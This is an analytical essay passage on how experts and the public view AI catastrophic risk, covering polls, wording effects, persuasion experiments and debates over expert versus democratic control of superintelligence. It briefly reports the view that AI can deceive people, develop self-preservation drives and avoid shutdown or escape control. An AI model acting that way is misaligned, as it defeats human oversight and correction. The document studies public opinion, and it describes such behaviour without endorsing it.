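Field suggests that some experts dismiss catastrophic risk because they have not read the research on it. He asked 111 experts to rate nine statements about AI and found two clusters of belief. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that its risks were overstated and that humans could always switch it off. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and were more likely to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

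These are clusters of opinions, and one person can hold opinions from both. In the sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77% in Field's table of results), so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated could reasonably do so.

Many of the experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. In Field's detailed results, 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field overstates this unfamiliarity in his abstract, where he writes that only 21% had heard of the term. Yet 51% of the sample expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many experts seem to accept much of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name.

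Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Even this may exaggerate its effect, because only about 23 people knew the term well or fairly well, and the sample included roughly ten safety researchers, who learn it as part of their job. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the danger.

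Field tested directly whether reading a warning changes experts' opinions. He gave each expert one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one from Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also much less than studying a subject. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the arguments, and their opinions hardly changed either.

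Some sceptics have technical reasons for their view. One of Field's respondents wrote that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Evidence that a model had pursued its own goals might change that person's mind, but more reading perhaps would not.

Unfamiliarity with AI safety probably explains a little of the disagreement among experts, and beliefs about what kind of thing AI is explain more. Unfamiliarity is an even worse explanation for the gap between experts and the public. Among Field's experts, those who knew least about AI safety were slightly less worried. The public presumably knows less about it than any of them, yet is more negative about AI than experts are.

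### What each group wants done

Experts and the public have similar views about regulation. In 2024, 56% of the experts surveyed by McClain and colleagues, and about six in ten members of the public, worried more that the American government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop it responsibly. Experts at universities were much more likely than those at private firms to distrust the companies (60% compared with 39%).

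Researchers and the public disagree more about how to protect people from AI's economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups about six policies between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, and about 400 members of the public. The table gives the share of each group in favour of each policy.

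| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 a year to retrain displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Longer and more generous unemployment benefits | 62.3% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% |
| A tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
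| A "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 44.6% |

All three groups liked retraining best, but the public also supported much broader help. The largest gap, 43 percentage points, was over guaranteed jobs. Economists opposed these even though they expected them to raise the share of people in the workforce more than any other policy. They expected monthly payments to lower that share, because some people would stop working.

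On average, economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030 and the public gave 18%, so different expectations about AI do not explain much of this gap. More likely, a guaranteed job is worth more to someone who expects to need one. Economists may also give more weight to costs that a short description leaves out. The samples are small, and neither the economists nor the policy specialists are AI researchers, so these results cannot show what the people in the UCL survey would want.

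Most of these policies would help people adapt to AI without changing how fast it develops. The "Manhattan Project", which would spend 0.4% of national output each year on AI research and infrastructure, is meant to speed up development. Of the three groups in the table, AI specialists were the least enthusiastic about it. Among the public, 45% supported it, although most Americans tell pollsters that AI is already moving too fast.

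## How firm are public views on superintelligence?

If 45% of Americans want a national project to speed up AI and 64% think AI is already moving too fast, at least 9% must hold both views. Some may have a good reason, such as wanting the government to lead development instead of private companies. Others may not have thought about either subject before a pollster asked. After polling Americans in 2023, Rethink Priorities warned that questions about AI might elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot and might not give again.

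People can form firm opinions quickly. Someone who learns that a motorway is planned through their village may object at once and still object ten years later. But a government that cites a poll needs to know whether there would still be a majority if the question were worded differently, or if respondents heard a good counterargument or had a few months to think.

### The Future of Life Institute poll

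In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute and found that 64% wanted superhuman AI never or only once it is safe. That figure combines the 30% who said nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

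The institute released the poll alongside a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. In its summary, it claims that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", counting only the people who chose "as quickly as possible". But another option, development through normal business processes, is at least as good a description of how companies develop AI now. Including the people who chose it raises support for the status quo to about 16%, which is still a small minority, so the institute's main point stands.

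Respondents first read a description that warned of a transition within months or even weeks and presented superhuman AI as able to "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". They also rated lists of benefits and risks, including the end of disease and human extinction. The pollster's report puts these ratings before the question of whether anyone should build such a system. If respondents saw them in that order, they had just been thinking about both outcomes when they answered that question.

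Yet respondents did not simply repeat what they had read. Few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, although the description told them that many researchers did. Respondents were also more likely to say "never" to superhuman AI (30%) than to expert-level AI (17%). The pollster's wording may have contributed to this difference, because it described the risks of superhuman AI as "extreme" and those of expert-level AI as "significant".

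Their answers about policy are less consistent. Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches one at a time, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. At least 37% must have supported both. They might want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But regulating advanced AI "like software" was at least as popular as the pause, so at least 28% must have supported both of those policies, and it is hard to see why someone who wanted an immediate pause would be content with the rules for ordinary software. Respondents didn't have to choose between the proposals, and some probably agreed with anything that sounded responsible.

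### How much the wording matters

Other polls suggest that the sponsor's interest did not distort the main result much. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a July and August 2025 survey that the polling firm funded itself. Of 1,509 adults, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. But the question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no experts who disagreed.

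In April 2023, shortly after YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question but added a short account of why some technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% support and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the drop. However, one of YouGov's three versions also included an opposing view and still found 60% support, so the difference may instead be due to the polls reaching different people.

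The answer options in a poll can affect the results more than how balanced the question is. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast when they could also call the pace fine (30%) or say they were uncertain (19%). It cites a poll from the same year in which 72% preferred to slow AI down.

In the clearest test, the AI Policy Institute presented several versions of the choice to the same 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its questions concerned a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe.

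| Question | Wait or ban | Other answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The fall from 63% to 21% would result if voters consistently ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Many Americans therefore seem to have this ranking, and a pollster who offers only two of the three options will find a majority for whichever ranks higher.

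The difference between 82% and 21% is harder to explain, because both proposals make companies wait for evidence of safety. The ban would have taken effect sooner, since it covered anything more powerful than today's AI. Voters may also have expected the standards to provide the same protection, as they included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. Or they may have agreed with the first statement because it sounded sensible and nobody had offered them an alternative.

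Mentioning a drawback does not necessarily reduce support for caution. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. About 80% said it should, and 9% preferred speed. But Gallup did not specify what people would lose if development slowed, and a voter who learned that it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment might answer differently.

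People also express less alarm when asked about AI in general than when asked about superhuman AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults just after the Future of Life Institute's poll ended and found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society. In the institute's poll, 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

None of these wordings produced a majority for leaving the companies alone. Americans' preference for caution is therefore much firmer than their support for any particular policy, including a ban.

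### Knowledge and concern

If fear of superintelligence came from ignorance, people who knew more about AI should be less afraid. Bryson Gillette asked its respondents 16 questions about what AI can already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got seven or fewer.

| | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
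| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to build it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Never build it, or only once it is safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |

High scorers were more worried than low scorers, and slightly more hopeful about science. But respondents earned some of their points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take action to avoid being shut down, and believing this is a reason to worry. Part of the link between knowledge and concern therefore comes from the choice of questions.

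Low scorers' answers also varied little from question to question. Between 51% and 59% of them called each of six benefits a good reason to build superhuman AI, and between 48% and 52% called each of six risks a good reason not to. People who had no opinion, or who clicked through the survey without reading it, could produce the same pattern, so the low scorers may have been less attentive as well as less informed.

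The pattern reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Among people who worked in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, compared with 39% of people with low quiz scores. The AI workers may understand the technology's limits better than a quiz can measure, or they may support it because it pays their wages. Some may just have agreed with everything. Heavy regulation was the most popular approach among these workers, so at least 4% of them supported both heavy regulation and no restrictions, and the overlap could be much larger. A national sample of 2,000 is also unlikely to contain many AI workers.

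These results give little support to the claim that fear of AI comes from ignorance. They also do not show that learning about AI makes people afraid, because people who score well on a quiz may differ in many other ways from those who do not. Experiments that give people new information are a better test.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that training on human writing might make AI easier to align. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and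 After a Public Event*.

Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys, and 54 of those did not change their answer. The mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but a median can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle change their answers.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
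|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which suggests that people who have not encountered the arguments do not hold firm views. Most of the public is probably more like the newcomers than the experts.

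The result for the ten self-described experts is weaker evidence, because even if experts were as likely to move up as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. Attendees rated their familiarity only after the event, so anyone surprised by the talk might have remembered knowing less than they had. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

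Written warnings can also change opinions. As a check on their main experiment about humanlike wording, Hou and colleagues gave 97 Americans articles on catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 37 times as likely if their confidence in testing had changed as if it had not.

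The evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which could have hidden a change. Still, people's general opinion of AI may shift more easily than their beliefs about whether humans could switch it off.

The effect of an argument also depends on whether people hear a reply to it. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people read arguments for taking AI risk seriously. Without counterarguments, their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3%. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. Kestin's audience heard objections too and still became more worried, but they had chosen to attend, and Soares was there to answer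 them.

Critics of existential warnings worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

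Reading the existential items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, people who read them also rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which might have been the feared distraction from those harms. That result was borderline after correcting for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

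Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop ordinary people from caring about bias or lost jobs. The critics may still be right that talk of extinction distracts governments and newspapers from these problems. A person can rate two dangers highly at once, but a parliament that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for everything else.

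### How long a change of mind lasts

None of these experiments followed up with people later, so nobody knows whether Kestin's audience was still more worried by the summer. Research on political persuasion suggests that much of the change would have faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with an AI model that tried to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

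The effect of persuasion shrinks further over longer gaps. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers recontacted 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after a persuasive conversation. People who had talked to an AI kept about 14% of the original change in attitude, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

If changes in opinion about AI risk fade at the same rate, the Harvard audience's average rise of 6.4 percentage points would shrink to about 2.5 points after a month and less than one point after ten months. For people who had heard only a little about the subject before, the rise would shrink from 12 points to less than two after ten months. This is only a rough guide, because the audience heard a talk rather than chatting with an AI model, and they could keep reading about the subject afterwards. News about AI might also renew their worry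 or undo it.

When a change in opinion fades, people may only be returning to the views they hear from friends and their usual news sources, so the fading does not show that their original opinion was firm.

### When citizens deliberate

Deliberative exercises give people time to learn and argue before they answer. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a broadly representative group, give its members balanced information and access to experts, let them discuss the subject in small groups, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually ends with joint recommendations.

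Opinions about AI can change when people talk them through. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) ran a forum on AI chatbots with participants from several countries. Some opinions changed substantially, and people who used chatbots and people who did not generally moved closer together. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in October 2025, the lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide matters such as jobs and housing. The lab has since led *People Shaping AI*, a forum on AI agents that involved several companies.

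A Swiss citizens' assembly came closer to the question of control. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a four-day meeting of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Their motto was "AI, good servant, bad master", and they wanted limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. But their 20 proposals were grouped under the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible practices, with no heading for superintelligence.

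That is a little surprising, because 63% of the 734 people surveyed before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's 40 members may have put this worry aside once they had time to think, or they may have chosen problems a Swiss canton could address. They were also volunteers from the 10% who answered the organisers' letter.

None of these exercises asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. The nearest American evidence comes from a University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons, in which people judged arguments for and against an international ban before giving their own view. Majorities of 60–64% found the arguments against a ban convincing, including the argument that enemies might use the weapons anyway, while 74–81% found the arguments for it convincing. In the end, 74% supported a treaty. A large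 majority can therefore favour caution even when most people find the opposing arguments convincing. The comparison is limited, however, because a ban on superintelligence, unlike a ban on a weapon, might require giving up medical cures.

### What would show a settled judgement

People are more likely to have a settled view of a danger if they think of it without prompting, and many still do not think of AI. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things that could cause human extinction within a century. Nine per cent mentioned AI, compared with 17% in a YouGov poll that listed it among possible causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, behind jobs and children.

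This may be changing in the United States. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* is based on a similar open question put to 300 people. The group's early surveys found that about 7% named AI, and by 2026 it put the share at 34%. With 300 people, each figure could be off by about five points, but the rise is far too large to be chance. If more people now think about the danger unprompted, their opinions may be firmer than those pollsters recorded in 2023.

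A national poll result can stay steady even if individuals have not made up their minds. Suppose 64% of people want caution in two polls a year apart. If everyone had a firm opinion, nobody would switch sides. If everyone answered afresh each time, with a 64% chance of choosing caution, 46% of people would switch, but both polls would show 64%. Trends such as those from Pew and Quinnipiac cannot distinguish between these cases unless the pollster compares each person's answers over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July. Repeating questions in this way would be more useful if pollsters tracked individuals.

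A real comparison would probably fall between the two extremes. If 14% of people switched sides, the simplest interpretation would be that about 70% had a settled view and the rest made up their minds afresh each time they were asked.

The strongest test would be a deliberative poll on superintelligence itself. Organisers would question a random sample of perhaps a thousand people, along with a control group that did not take part in the deliberation. Participants would hear the best cases for building superintelligence soon, for waiting and for never building it, each made by people who believe it. They would also have to say what they would give up for caution, for instance whether they would still wait if waiting delayed cures for common diseases by five years, or by twenty. The organisers would ask everyone the same questions again a year later, in more than one wording.

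If most participants still wanted to wait after all that, and most of them had also wanted to wait at the start, it would be hard to dismiss their view as a product of the polling. If support for waiting collapsed once people heard about the delayed cures, governments could learn from the 64% only how Americans react to a short description of a frightening machine.

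## Should public opinion decide whether superintelligence is built?

Even if a deliberative poll found that most Americans still wanted to wait before building superintelligence, a government would have to decide how much weight to give their view if experts disagreed. Governments faced the same problem over pesticides and nuclear reactors long before AI. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known opposing answers.

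### What people mean by risk

In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked small groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while fifteen risk experts put it 20th, behind swimming and bicycles. The experts' ranking closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. The lay rankings did not. Both lay groups put nuclear power first even though their estimates of the deaths it caused in an average year were among the lowest on the list.

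Slovic's team also had people rate hazards on scales, such as how new each one was and whether people chose to expose themselves to it, and then worked out which ratings tended to rise and fall together. Psychologists call this the psychometric model. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic described two main groups of ratings. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

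Slovic accepted that lay people sometimes lack facts, but argued that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. On average, a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year causes as many deaths as one with a 1 in 8.2 million yearly chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. Someone can accept this arithmetic and still think the second hazard is worse, for example because they care about humanity's future as well as the number of deaths.

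Superintelligence would probably rate near the top on both dimensions. It could kill everyone without giving them any choice, which puts it close to nuclear war on dread. It is also about as unfamiliar as genetic engineering was in the 1980s. This placement is an inference from Slovic's scales, not a survey result. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applied the psychometric model to AI in general, not superintelligence specifically.

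Objecting to a risk may also be different from dreading it. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined nine of these ratings and found that, for half the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third group. The YouGov respondent who believed in AI but didn't want Musk or Altman deciding for her seems to have been objecting to this lack of control.

### Sunstein's case for experts

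Sunstein thinks strong emotions make people bad at weighing risks. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on it and largely ignore how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving an electric shock. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the typical amount for the $20 loss rose from $1 to $18, while the amount for the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

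Polls on superintelligence leave plenty of room for this mistake, because people can express concern about extinction without considering the odds.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before the evidence is firm. He objects that every option carries some risk, so a strict version of the principle would forbid all of them. Stopping superintelligence, for example, would prolong the danger from diseases it might have cured. He would give more power to experts who are protected from political pressure and would compare the costs and benefits of each option.

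Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that people's fears partly express their idea of a good society, so experts who dismiss the fears as errors also dismiss the values behind them. Sunstein answered that governments should respect people's values but need not act on their factual mistakes. Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that the two are hard to separate, because values shape what experts believe as well.

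The Cultural Cognition Project (2016) discusses an experiment that grew out of this dispute. People who were good with numbers were better than others at interpreting data about a skin cream. When similar numbers were about gun control, they tended to do well mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. So careful reasoning doesn't reliably correct bias. But political values explain less about people's views on AI than on guns, since majorities in both American parties think AI is moving too fast.

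Cost-benefit analysis also depends on values. Slides published by NBER, an American economic research organisation, set out a model by the economist Charles Jones in which society chooses how many years, T, to use a powerful but dangerous AI. Income grows at a rate g, and there is a yearly extinction risk of δ. The best choice of T gives the highest value of

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Suppose that using a superintelligent AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's income. If every doubling of income adds equally to wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4.4%. The two calculations make the same assumptions about the AI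 but differ in how much extra wealth matters to people who are already comfortable, and knowing more computer science would not settle that.

Sunstein's method doesn't necessarily favour building superintelligence either. America's *Laws of Fear*, a hostile review, accuses him of taking industry's side, but it also describes his "anti-catastrophe principle", which reserves precaution for potentially catastrophic harms. If nobody can put a probability on such a harm, he sees a case for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

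*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) gives an example in which 10 million people face a risk of between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, which means 250 to 500 deaths. Officials can use a range like that. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, however, the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. A rule of avoiding the worst case doesn't settle whether to ban superintelligence, because a ban could also end in extinction if somebody built it in secret.

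Some economists would still use cost-benefit analysis. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, said in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that extinction risk is hard to fit into the usual framework, but that abandoning the framework would mean losing a disciplined way to consider how large the loss would be. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify heavy spending on safety, and that in some cases the best choice is not to build at all. Expert analysis and public caution can therefore lead to the same policy.

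### How the argument over nuclear power turned out

France began a huge reactor-building programme in 1974 without a parliamentary vote, and nuclear plants came to supply about 70% of its electricity. Germany, which had a strong protest movement, closed its last three reactors in 2023 while still burning coal.

The experts were right about ordinary years. For the same amount of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mainly through air pollution. Precaution also did some harm, as Sunstein would expect. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the evacuation and its aftermath led to about 2,000 deaths, far more than the radiation caused.

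But experts may have underestimated the chance of rare disasters. An official American study in 1975 put the risk of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, so that rate implies roughly one such accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the rate were right, the chance of three or more would be only about 8%. This is fairly weak evidence against the estimate, especially because the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

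None of this shows who should have decided. France may have judged the risk well, or it may have taken a bad gamble and been lucky. A German who preferred dirtier electricity to a small chance of another Chernobyl may have had the facts right. But some of the coal smoke drifted into neighbouring countries, where people had no vote on Germany's reactors.

Austria and Sweden both held referendums on nuclear power. In 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of about 30,000 not to open a finished nuclear plant, and it never opened. Swedes voted in 1980, but all three options on the ballot involved eventually phasing out nuclear power. Parliament set a deadline of 2010. Because the phase-out was slow, Parliament could still reverse it, and in 2010 it voted to allow replacement reactors.

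### Experts without a track record

When Slovic's team collected its rankings, engineers had been running power reactors for more than twenty years. Nobody has run a superintelligence, so AI experts have no such record to check their forecasts against. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme, concludes that experts disagree too much for it to judge whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

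Sunstein's proposal also needs experts protected from outside pressure, but many of the people with the best knowledge of the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology they assess. They add that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed, so a confident expert may not be well informed. Safety researchers also have a stake, because their funding depends on other people taking the danger seriously.

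These are reasons to trust experts less, but not to settle technical questions by polling. Whether a superintelligence would shut down when its off switch is used does not depend on what people believe about it. *The Psychology of risk* describes a view, common among social scientists, that risk is inherently subjective and does not exist independently of people's minds and cultures. That view is plausible only as an account of how people rank dangers.

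### Questions of fact and questions of consent

Technical evidence should determine the answer to whether people could control a superintelligence, but whether some people may impose the risk on everyone else depends on consent. A surgeon usually knows better than the patient how dangerous an operation is, but still needs the patient's permission.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on philosophers who defend democracy without denying that experts know more. One of them, Thomas Christiano, argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A company that builds a superintelligence without public permission fails that test, even if its engineers are right about the risk. *The Right to AI* (2025) starts from a similar principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and argues for public involvement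 in AI systems that influence loans and university admissions. People surely have a stronger claim to a say in whether superintelligence is built, since it could kill them.

The public could set the highest risk it would accept, and experts could judge whether a system met that limit. Experts would have no special authority to decide that a 5% risk is acceptable, and a vote would not change the size of the risk. However, experts' estimates differ so much that the choice of which experts to believe could decide the outcome. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the tests, and on who would run them, before anyone knew the results.

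### What would count as public consent

In Hardin's announcement, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, but it asked only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

Consent from every person on Earth is impossible, and a rule requiring it would also forbid airports and power stations. The institute asks for "strong public buy-in" in the statement it released with its poll, but doesn't say how to measure it. Poll answers change with the wording, so a law passed after open debate, or a referendum with fair options, would be better evidence of consent.

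*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political legitimacy depends on informed consent, and that nobody can commit to something they do not understand. If even the engineers cannot say what goals a system has, voters cannot give informed consent to it. They could still consent to a procedure, such as allowing a launch only after independent evaluators find that the risk is below an agreed limit, but the evaluators would need tests that can measure that risk.

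*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), discussing AI systems already in use, points out that consent normally includes the power to withdraw it. Swedish voters had that power over their reactors, but no vote could remove a superintelligence that had escaped control. There is good reason to require more than a bare majority for building, since that decision may be final, while a country that decides to wait can vote again the next year.

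It is also unclear which public should decide. If each country chooses for itself, the one most willing to build decides for all the others. If 20 countries could build a superintelligence and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be only 12%. A worldwide vote would avoid this problem, but no institution exists to hold one, and a vote would still leave out people who have not been born.

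People who would be harmed by waiting also have a claim to be considered. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* challenges the view that the risk of extinction outweighs the lives that faster technology might save. A 70-year-old with cancer has not consented to a moratorium either, and ending it later would not help someone who had died during it.

Still, a dying man may take an untested drug himself, but that doesn't entitle him to put it in his neighbours' water. Waiting to build superintelligence leaves him with an illness he already has, while launching it exposes his neighbours to a new danger. Many people think this difference matters, but those who judge a policy only by its results may not. The man still dies if his neighbours vote to wait.

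The campaigners Hardin quotes say that controllable AI tools could help cure diseases without a superintelligence. If so, sick people would lose much less from a ban. If not, healthy voters who choose to wait are asking sick people to bear most of the harm, and owe them at least a much larger effort to find cures by other means.

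## How stories, polls and expert warnings have reached governments

No country has held a referendum on whether companies may build superintelligence. Public fears and expert warnings have reached governments less directly, and their influence there is easy to exaggerate. When a president watches a film and later signs an order, or scientists publish a warning and a summit follows, the first event seems to have caused the second. Better evidence of influence comes from people involved who said what influenced them, or from a policy containing something that officials were not already preparing.

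### The film behind a computer-security directive

The strongest example of fiction reaching a government is *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) draws on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms, he retold the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, America's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a national security directive on protecting computers and telecommunications.

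The president's question started the process, but it explains the policy's timing better than its content. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Vessey could answer within a week because he took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's link with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham, who became the directive's main author, knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and that those countries could someday do the same to America.

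Other documents also suggest that officials were ready to act. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) replaced an earlier presidential directive and continued programmes begun under it. An internal NSA memo, quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a privacy group's history of the dispute, states that the agency "engineered" the 1984 directive. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the directive followed the main lines of a House subcommittee's recommendations. Real hackers had also given Congress a reason to look into the subject. In the summer of 1983, newspapers widely reported that a group of Milwaukee teenagers had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

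Even the film owed its plausibility to an expert, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation. Since 1967, 16 years before Reagan saw the film and learned of the danger, Ware had been warning specialists that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and roam around it. When the screenwriters asked him whether their plot was realistic, he told them that some officers left a line into the military computer open so that they could work from home at weekends.

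New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the *WarGames* case one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The case is a good example of a film leading a president to ask a question. Without the film, the NSA would probably have got a similar directive later, or a weaker one.

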